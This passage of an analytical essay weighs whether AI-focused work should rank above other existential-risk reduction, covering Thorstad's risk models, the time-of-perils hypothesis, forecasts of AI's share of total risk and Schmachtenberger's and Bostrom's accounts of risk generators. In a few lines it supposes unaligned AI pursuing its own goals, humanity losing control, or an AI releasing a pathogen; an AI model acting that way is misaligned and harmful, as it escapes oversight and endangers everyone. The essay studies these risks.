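Thorstad assumes that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, while many governments are willing to pay tens of thousands of dollars. After both corrections, the programme costs far more than $100 per year of life in both models. At a total risk of 20 per cent, most of the cost estimates are too high even for governments.

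If total risk is 1 per cent, adding background risk alone barely changes the programme's estimated value, because Thorstad's first formula makes two changes that happen to nearly cancel out at that level. The original calculation multiplies one century's expected catastrophes by the whole million-year future. Thorstad adds background risk, which makes the programme less valuable, but he also assumes that the programme lowers biological risk in every century, which makes it more valuable.

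The most dramatic figures also combine a high estimate of total risk with a low estimate of biological risk. In Models 2 and 3, the chance of a biological catastrophe is at most about one in 7,000 per century, so at a total risk of 20 per cent nearly all the danger comes from elsewhere. Ord, whose total is about as high, puts the risk from engineered pandemics alone at one in 30. With his figures for both b and r, and a cut in risk that lasts only for this century, the cost is about $125 per year of life. That is close to the charities' $100, even though the calculation includes every correction for background risk and assumes that humanity never becomes any safer.

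The objection is therefore strongest against work on a risk that makes up a small share of the total. In Thorstad's formula, cutting one risk by a fraction f for one century is worth f × v × b/r, where b/r is that risk's share of the total. The formula doesn't count against work on AI in particular unless AI is a small part of the total risk.

### The time of perils

All these results assume that risk never falls. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets gaining the power to destroy themselves, and some learning to control it in time.

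*High risk, low reward* adds this to the model. The perilous period lasts N centuries at a risk of r, after which the risk drops to r_low. The value of starting the safe period is then V = v(1 − r_low)/r_low, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The first term, the extra value gained during the perilous period, cannot exceed v. Any astronomical value must come from the second term, which shrinks quickly as the perilous period gets longer. The next table shows the value of a 10 per cent cut if the perilous risk is 20 per cent per century.

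| Risk afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and survivors can expect a long life, precautions are well worth taking. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

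Whether the perilous period will be short is an empirical question, and Thorstad finds the usual arguments for a short period weak. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the period, which raises separate questions.

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad complains that neither explains how this would reduce risk by the enormous factor required. For example, Ord counts unity among the virtues humanity might acquire. But if a country with 5 per cent of the world's population came to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, the stakes it considers would rise only twentyfold. For India or China, they would rise less than sevenfold.

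The economic argument, which is more detailed, rests on a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people in the model get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so society moves labour and research into safety. Under some conditions, risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero, which is the kind of decline the finite-sum condition requires. Thorstad counts this argument among the best for the hypothesis. His main doubt is that consumption drives risk in the model, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could send one towards Earth. The result also assumes that society spends its resources optimally, though each country would prefer to let the others pay for preventing extinction.

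Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand this century, a negligible part of the one in six he estimates for all existential risks. A colony on Mars would protect much less against a hostile AI system or people determined to spread an engineered virus, and settlements around distant stars are many centuries away at best.

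These objections show that nobody has a good proof that the perilous period will be short, but it doesn't follow that risk will stay at 20 per cent a century. That is also a strong claim about the distant future. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting another million years would be about one in 10^969, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence.

### How much difference a small hope makes

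The constant-risk model treats later risk as known. If that risk is uncertain, the right method is to calculate the value of survival for each possible level of risk and then average those values. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that later risk is 20 per cent per century and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.01 per cent. Surviving this century is worth 5v in the first case and 10,000v in the second, for an average of about 1,000v, nearly all of which comes from the less likely case. Averaging the risks first gives a risk of about 18 per cent and a value of less than 6v, which is far too low.

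Survival would also be evidence about which case is true. If humanity lasted another twenty centuries, someone who began with those odds should then put the chance of the safer case at about 91 per cent, because a species facing a 20 per cent risk each century would probably have died out by then.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this way against Thorstad. It supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reduce risk to nearly zero, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would kill everyone before then. Preventing a catastrophe now is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed to follow. But the essay starts from estimates as high as 10^52 future lives, so dividing by a hundred hardly matters.

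The reply works well against the claim that later risk cancels out the value of survival. It is less convincing as an argument that this value is astronomical, since that depends on multiplying tiny probabilities by numbers nobody can check. A commenter on the essay notes that the case for reducing risk, which used to require only a dangerous technology and a large future, now requires a technology that can nearly eliminate every other risk if people use it well, and that many potential supporters do not believe in such a technology.

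A report by David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tries to list every premise required by the most popular version of this case, in which AI that does what people intend brings the time of perils to an end. Bernard finds 18 premises that it may need, including that this AI can deal with the other existential risks, that it stays aligned indefinitely, and that there are no unknown dangers ahead. If all 18 were necessary and independent, 50 per cent confidence in each would give the case a probability of 0.00038 per cent, and 75 per cent confidence in each would give it 0.56 per cent.

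Bernard offers those figures only as an illustration, and they exaggerate the difficulty. Many of the premises are likely to be true or false together, since an AI capable of preventing pandemics is probably also better at stopping other AI systems. Several have nothing to do with whether risk will fall, such as the premises that the lives of future animals will not be too bad and that the value of the world is the sum of the value in each life. Those two matter to whether a long future would be overwhelmingly valuable.

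### Which assumptions drive the answer

Another Rethink Priorities study, Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, tests the model under 20 combinations of assumptions about risk and value. It works in years instead of centuries and lets the effects of an action last from one to 2,000 years. Its unit of value is one year of humanity at its present population and quality of life.

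The study compares constant risk with a time of perils, gradually decaying risk and two "great filters", which are periods of high risk separated by a calmer one. The figures below are for an action that cuts existing risk by 0.01 per cent for five years.

| Risk over time | Every year equally valuable | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| Gradually decaying | 0.0005 | 0.56 |
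| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 44,100 |

The smallest figure, 0.0005 years, is still about four hours of life for everyone on Earth, or four million years of life in total. Moving from constant risk to a time of perils multiplies the value by 18 if every year is equally valuable, but by about 160,000 if value grows cubically, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions. Astronomical value therefore requires a future that is both safe and growing. With the study's default settings, a gradual decline in risk adds little, which fits the finding that risk has to fall quickly.

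A second filter reduces the value by only about a fifth. This weakens the argument that solving one problem is pointless because another will follow. One more dangerous period does limited damage to the value if humanity is likely to survive it, but an endless series of them would make the value collapse.

How long an action's effects last also makes a large difference. In the time of perils with constant value, extending the effects from five years to fifty makes the action ten times as valuable. Extending them from fifty to five hundred only a little more than doubles its value, because the perilous period ends before the effects do. If the effects last two thousand years, the action is worth more with two filters than with one, because it still lowers the risk when the second arrives. Muñoz Morán hypothesizes that effects rarely last more than fifty years, but warns that there is very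 little data to fit such a model to.

### What this does to the three conclusions

The mathematics strongly supports the claim that AI-focused work is not enough for lasting survival. If the non-AI risks sum to infinity over time, the chance of surviving forever is zero even after AI risk is removed. Removing any other single risk has the same result if the rest continue to recur.

The low-value claim, that AI-focused work is worth little, is much weaker. Even if risk stays at 20 per cent per century, removing 10 points of AI risk now is worth half a century of human existence. With ten billion people alive, that is 500 billion years of life. At the $100 per year of life that Thorstad uses for the best health charities, doing as much good elsewhere would cost $50 trillion. The value is small only in comparison with a future lasting millions of years. Schmachtenberger remarks that handling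 one scenario gains little time, but the gain depends on r, the risk per century. Humanity could expect about 1/r centuries after each success, which is two centuries at a risk of 50 per cent and a hundred at 1 per cent.

The priority claim, that AI-focused work should rank below work on the generating process, gains the most. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century, with 10 points of it from AI, and will stay at 20 per cent unless someone changes the generating process. A reform that lowered the risk to 0.1 per cent from the next century onwards would raise the value of reaching that century from 5v to 1,000v. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching it, so the reform is worth 796v, compared with 0.5v for removing this century's AI risk. The reform would be the better choice even if its chance of success were one in a thousand.

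But this result is sensitive to the assumption that nothing else will make the future safe. If there is a 10 per cent chance that later risk will fall to 0.1 per cent without the reform, removing the AI risk is worth about 10v, and the reform needs about a one in 70 chance of success to match it. The reform also comes too late for the fifth of futures in which a catastrophe happens this century, and removing the AI risk would save half of those.

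## How much of the risk comes from AI

Premise 3 is that the risks other than AI are large or keep recurring. The best-known estimates of their size are still Ord's, from 2020. His total of one in six for the next hundred years includes a one in ten chance of a catastrophe caused by "unaligned" AI. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he got the AI figure by multiplying two guesses: about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity in that time, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

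Ord puts the total existential risk at one in six, which leaves an 83 per cent chance of survival. AI accounts for 60 per cent of that total, or a risk of one in ten. If the risks are independent, removing AI risk completely would raise the chance of survival to 83/0.9, or about 93 per cent, which still leaves about a one in 14 chance of catastrophe.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from things people might do. Ord gives one in 30 to engineered pandemics, one in 30 to unforeseen human-caused dangers, and one in 50 to a miscellaneous group that includes permanent dystopia, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. He gives one in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together with the figure for AI, these combine to slightly more than one in six because Ord rounded them.

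More than half of the non-AI risk therefore comes from the unforeseen and miscellaneous groups. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls both figures surprisingly high and suggests that, if Ord is roughly right, broad work such as improving how institutions make decisions may deserve more emphasis. The size of these groups gives some support to system-level work, since a project can't target a danger nobody has foreseen. But the estimates for these groups also have the least evidence behind them of any part of Ord's total.

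Ord's figure for nuclear war understates the danger from war in general. He kept it low partly because there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction, as he explained in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024). Yet he told Wiblin and colleagues that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century. Most of that must come indirectly, for example from governments at war developing biological weapons. In this respect, war is a risk factor, meaning something that raises existential risk without itself being the catastrophe.

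### Why natural risks are small

Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. The main evidence for such a low figure is that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk were 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion. At one in 670 per century, the chance would be 5 per cent, and at one in 2,000, it would be 37 per cent. Ord concludes that the risk is probably below one in 2,000. The argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered.

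Humanity's survival doesn't establish the lower figure of one in 10,000 per century. At that level of risk, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would be 82 per cent, only about twice the chance at one in 2,000. The longer history of the genus *Homo* is somewhat stronger evidence for the lower figure. There is also a selection effect, because anyone able to look back will find that their species survived, however dangerous its past was. For asteroids, at least, scientists have models and evidence that don't depend on humanity's survival.

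The argument also assumes that natural risk hasn't been rising, and it works better for extinction than for a permanent collapse. The first assumption is less certain for natural pandemics, because air travel now spreads diseases faster, though medicine has also become far better at fighting them. Ord thinks it is hard to say how these changes balance out, and puts the risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000 too.

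None of this applies to engineered pandemics, which he considers over 300 times as dangerous. A natural pathogen evolves to spread, and killing its host is an advantage only if it helps the pathogen spread. A person designing a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible. The technology is also so new that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about its risk.

### What has changed since 2020

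In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reconsidered four of the risks. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer on the worst path and scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the money for nuclear peace work had withdrawn. He called the changes in pandemic and AI risk mixed. In AI, for instance, the race between large companies had worsened, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

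Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the original ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed by that much.

Other well-known estimates cover only AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

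These figures can't test premise 3 because they don't include estimates of other risks. Someone who puts AI risk at 20 per cent might put all other risks at 2 per cent or at 40. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, however, covers both. According to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the mean Metaculus forecast in March 2026 was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

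### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful comparison of the risks comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of short-term forecasting. As Clancy (2023) describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, participants first made forecasts on their own, then discussed them within their own group. The organisers next merged the groups so that experts and superforecasters could debate each other, and finally showed each team the other teams' reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

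Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. They defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert put it at 6 per cent. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives median estimates for extinction from AI of 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. The corresponding medians for nuclear war were 0.074 and 0.55 per cent.

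Superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but they thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13 per cent). AI's share of the risk therefore depends on how severe an event has to be before it counts.

The organisers kept questions about extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys, because they feared that the discussion would spread dangerous ideas. Bridget Williams's summary, also written with the institute, gives median estimates of 0.012 per cent for superforecasters and 1.01 per cent for experts on biological risk. Clancy reports much closer answers, 4 and 10.25 per cent, for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2100. The groups therefore disagreed more about whether a pandemic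 could kill nearly everyone than about whether a terrible one would happen.

Superforecasters' median estimates for the separate causes add up to about 0.47 per cent, less than half of their 1 per cent estimate for the total. Medians need not add up, and some participants may have had other dangers in mind. Because of this gap, AI accounts for 38 per cent of the stated total but about 80 per cent of the sum of the named causes.

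Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion in the tournament, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed.

### Forecasts from 2026

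The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel called LEAP, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, both from any cause and from AI directly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for two scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or beat the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow scenario, it is only a capable assistant.

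If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause. If progress is slow, the AI figure falls to 2 per cent. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67 per cent in the rapid scenario and about 30 per cent in the slow one.

| Forecasters | Outcome and horizon | From AI | All causes | AI's share |
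|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 16.7% | 60% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 6% | 50% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3% | 5% | about 60% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2.13% | 9.05% | 24% |
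| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity killed, by 2100 | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over a tenth of humanity killed, by 2100 | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | Over a tenth of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2% | about 7% (implied) | about 30% |

The tournament experts' shares are rough, because the AI figures come from AI specialists and the totals come from experts in several fields. The last four rows cover events that humanity would probably survive, so they are only indirect evidence about existential risk.

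The risk from other causes is about the same in the two LEAP scenarios, at roughly 5 per cent. AI's share is larger in the rapid scenario because the estimated risk from AI is higher. That scenario would also require a great deal of progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence as AI able to outperform most professionals, and gives the panel's median date for it as 2050. The panel presumably considers the rapid scenario unlikely by 2030, so its overall estimate of AI's share should be below 67 per cent.

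How far below is hard to work out, because averaging the two shares requires the probability of each scenario. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the panel had instead estimated what percentage of its members would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Forecasters disagree on where AI risk ends and other risks begin. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's discussion of pandemics includes the possibility that language models will help terrorists make pathogens. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) counts the same danger as AI risk. For that study, researchers asked language models for the chance that AI advances cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, using a question from a 2023 survey of AI experts. They then asked for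 the most likely cause, and one of the four options was malicious use, with AI-enabled bioterrorism as an example.

Ord's own one-in-ten figure for "unaligned" AI is ambiguous too. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists several things it might cover, including systems that pursue their own goals, systems that obey a malicious owner, and systems that unintentionally destabilise nuclear strategy. Ord concentrates on the first but mentions deliberate misuse as another threat, and the essay leaves unresolved whether his figure includes it.

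The tournament had a similar difficulty. Experts estimated a much higher overall risk from pathogens than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave similar estimates for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. LEAP respondents who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

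*Improving judgments of existential risk* describes a scenario in which a war between great powers in the 2030s turns both biological and nuclear, automated weapons make it worse, and at least 600 million people die. A forecaster could reasonably classify this catastrophe under war, pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI.

Whether we count a catastrophe under AI or under another cause can change AI's share of the risk greatly without changing the total. In Ord's estimates, AI accounts for 10 of about 16.7 percentage points of risk, or 60 per cent. If all engineered pandemics counted as AI catastrophes because their makers used AI, AI's share would rise to about 80 per cent. If a third of Ord's AI risk were misuse that belonged under pandemics and war, AI's share would fall to 40 per cent.

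Premise 2 depends on the same choice of labels, so the argument has to use one definition throughout. It is a mistake to use a broad definition to show that AI is most of the problem and then describe the solution using a narrow one that leaves out work such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### How far to trust the numbers

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that there is no standard method either, so each estimate reflects one person's views on questions such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI estimate alone were off by up to that much, AI's share of the total risk could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent.

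Even that range may be too narrow. James Fodor, who wrote *Critical review of The Precipice*, put the risk of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005 per cent, according to Hadshar. That is one 20,000th of Ord's figure, though Ord's covers other existential catastrophes as well as extinction. Fodor argues that the size of the numbers matters because Ord's central thesis is that present risk is too high for humanity to sustain for long.

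Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on questions that resolve within a couple of years, and nobody knows whether the skill extends to 2100. Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put AI extinction at 0.088 per cent, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. But this is weak evidence that the low figures are right, because the top fifth's advantage came from predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another.

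The experts were an unusual sample. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, and worry about existential risk is common in that movement. The biological risk experts' figure of 1.01 per cent is based on the only seven who answered the final survey.

The way a survey asks its question can matter even more. In one survey, discussed in the comments on the institute's announcement, members of the public gave extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it probably mattered less in the tournament, because superforecasters are used to small probabilities and most experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still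 change an estimate tenfold. People may also anchor on published figures, in which case agreement between later estimates and Ord's is weaker evidence than it seems.

Some of these errors partly cancel out in comparisons between risks. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general. Doubling every estimate leaves AI's share of the risk unchanged. This is a reason to trust the ranking of the causes more than the absolute estimates, though different definitions can still change the ranking.

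In every set of extinction forecasts in the table, AI is the largest named cause, even among superforecasters, who think extinction very unlikely. Without AI, the remaining risk ranges from about 0.6 per cent in the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction to about 9 per cent in the experts' forecasts of catastrophe. These risks are alarmingly high for events this severe, but they reduce the value of removing AI risk this century by less than a tenth.

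The forecasts offer much less evidence about whether the risks keep recurring, since hardly any of them go beyond 2120. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Superforecasters gave 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, while AI experts gave 6 and 7 per cent. Hadshar presents these answers as estimates of AI risk, although the question didn't specify a cause. Superforecasters expected most of the risk up to 2200 to come after 2100, while the experts expected most of it to come before then.

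## The idea that one process generates the risks

Forecasters estimate the chance of each catastrophe separately, so their estimates can't show whether the catastrophes have a common cause. Premise 4 is that they do have one, and that people can change it. Daniel Schmachtenberger has worked out this idea in the most detail. On Civilization Emerging, he applies it only to human-induced risks, all of which he attributes to two "generator functions": rivalry combined with growing technology, and fragile built systems that wear out the natural systems they depend on.

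### Rivalry multiplied by technology

Schmachtenberger calls a contest rivalrous if one person, company or country tries to get ahead in a way that can come at the expense of another or of something everyone shares. On the podcast Future Thinkers, he explains that rivals harm each other directly, as in war, and harm the commons by competing for scarce resources and leaving pollution for others to deal with.

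People have fought wars and ruined farmland for thousands of years. Schmachtenberger thinks technology has now made the same behaviour fatal, and on The Jim Rutt Show he explains why by comparing technology with evolution. Lions become slightly faster through rare mutations. They catch the slowest gazelles, so the next generation of gazelles is faster too, and neither species gets far ahead. People improve their tools by thinking about them, which is much quicker than evolution. A lion that suddenly became a thousand times faster would eat all the gazelles and then starve. Technology has also made power more unequal among people. The strongest lion is perhaps twice as powerful as a typical one, but a president with nuclear weapons can kill vastly more people than an ordinary citizen.

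According to Schmachtenberger, a group that gains an advantage from a new technology uses it, and its rivals copy and improve the technology because otherwise they would lose. He argues that each round leaves everyone more powerful and just as willing to harm outsiders, so the harm grows exponentially and eventually exceeds what the planet can absorb. Since he believes nobody can stop technology from advancing, he concludes that the rivalry has to end.

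Schmachtenberger applies this to AI on The Great Simplification, a podcast presented by Nate Hagens. A company might promote an AI system because it could help cure cancer, although the same knowledge of proteins could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company stops to assess that danger properly, it loses the market to a competitor that doesn't. Even a well-meaning developer may cut corners because it believes a less ethical one would otherwise win. Hagens objected that almost no products would reach the market if companies tested everything. Schmachtenberger accepted that there would be far fewer, and thought the world would be better for it.

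Schmachtenberger's argument is weakest where it moves from the power to do harm to harm itself. The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, as Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Schmachtenberger could reply that even a small yearly chance of nuclear war adds up over the centuries. But then his conclusion depends on how that chance changes over time, which can't be inferred from exponential growth in technology alone.

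### Built systems that wear out natural ones

The other generator concerns the difference between complicated and complex systems. People have to design and repair complicated systems, such as power grids, while complex systems, such as forests, organise and repair themselves. Modern civilisation takes materials from complex systems and returns waste that nothing reuses. These flows, which Schmachtenberger calls "open loops", deplete some things, such as fresh water, and let others, such as pollutants, accumulate, until nature is less able to recover from shocks. The built world is fragile too, and its parts increasingly depend on one another. He thinks earlier civilisations collapsed for related reasons, but those collapses were local, and the present civilisation covers the whole planet.

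Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* applies this to Carrington events, which are solar storms as large as the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859. It calls them "almost definitely existential" because of the technology they would disable, but doesn't defend this strong claim. A long failure of the world's power grids might kill billions of people, but that alone wouldn't make it existential. The example still makes the mechanism clear. The storm is natural, but dependence on electricity makes it so dangerous.

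Competition makes this problem worse, since a company that leaves its waste for others to clean up can undercut one that doesn't. But a single society with no rivals could still exhaust its soil, out of ignorance or because its members would rather eat well now. So the two generators overlap but are not the same process.

Schmachtenberger does suggest a deeper cause of both. In his account, science has given people a solid theory of causation, and therefore great power, but they have no equally solid theory of choice for deciding how to use it, so they fall back on game theory. This comes closer to a single origin, but it resembles Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and it is just as hard to turn into a plan.

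### Why he thinks separate fixes only buy time

A simple model of exponential growth illustrates Schmachtenberger's pessimism about single risks. If the harm from rivalry doubles every 20 years and a safeguard halves it, the harm returns to its original level after 20 years. In general, dividing the harm by k delays it by log₂ k doubling times. A safeguard that removes 90 per cent of the harm delays it by about 66 years, and one that removes 99 per cent delays it by about 133. The figures are invented, but they show how even a very good safeguard could delay the harm for a surprisingly short time.

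Schmachtenberger also argues that people can't prevent a harm while others have a strong incentive to cause it, because someone will find a way to profit and then use the profits to influence the laws that were supposed to prevent the harm. Jim Rutt, the host, suggested a more moderate alternative of getting money out of politics, making companies pay for the damage they cause, and managing shared resources by the methods that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. Schmachtenberger called this formally impossible.

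That is hard to reconcile with what he says on The Great Simplification, where he accepts that states can prevent most destructive races within their own borders. A national park keeps its trees because the police will arrest anyone who cuts them down, even though loggers still compete everywhere else. He adds that states don't always do this, and that none has priced oil properly. But if laws can contain rivalry inside a country, rivalry isn't fatal in itself. The problem is that nobody can enforce such laws on countries with nuclear weapons, a diagnosis much closer to Bostrom's.

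### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have made a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard couldn't have kept that secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments would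 have had to confiscate the world's glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance, without electricity. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse completely.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

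- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People have very diverse motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis is weaker than a claim about existential catastrophe. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

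He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives can cause it | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
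| 2b | A great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Rivalry is central to the first-strike example, but the danger from easy bombs doesn't depend on it. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 800 such people in the world. Bostrom's examples of their motives include delusion and wanting to see what would happen, neither of which involves trying to get ahead of anyone. Hidden dangers fit premise 4 even less well. Bostrom stipulates that in these cases even well-coordinated people would go ahead, because they would wrongly believe the benefits exceeded the risks.

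### Traps that nobody wants

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after a figure in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, has a broader target than either Bostrom or Schmachtenberger. According to Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everybody hates, and answers that no one does so on purpose. The Alignment Forum's *Moloch* describes the trap as arising when competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who refuse die out, so eventually everyone left has made the sacrifice, and all are worse off with nobody ahead.

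Liv Boeree gives the example of military spending on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Every country would be better off if all spent less, but none can safely cut spending alone. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold such traps in check, and that technology will weaken all three. One outcome he fears is a superintelligence that harms everyone by pursuing some meaningless goal. His concern is the loss of everything people value, so a civilisation that survived by sacrificing all of it would still count as a disaster.

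Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that changing this to 95 per cent would be almost enough to avoid his conclusion. That is plausible for a village that shares a pasture, but less reassuring where the least scrupulous competitor sets the pace, because a little goodwill among the others won't slow that competitor down.

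Cremer and Kemp are more interested in how societies turn hazards into disasters. In *Democratising Risk* they recommend following researchers who break risk down into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and the response, which can itself do harm. One example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The spraying doesn't look like a global catastrophe on its own, but if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption stopped it for a long time, temperatures would rise rapidly just when people were least able to cope.

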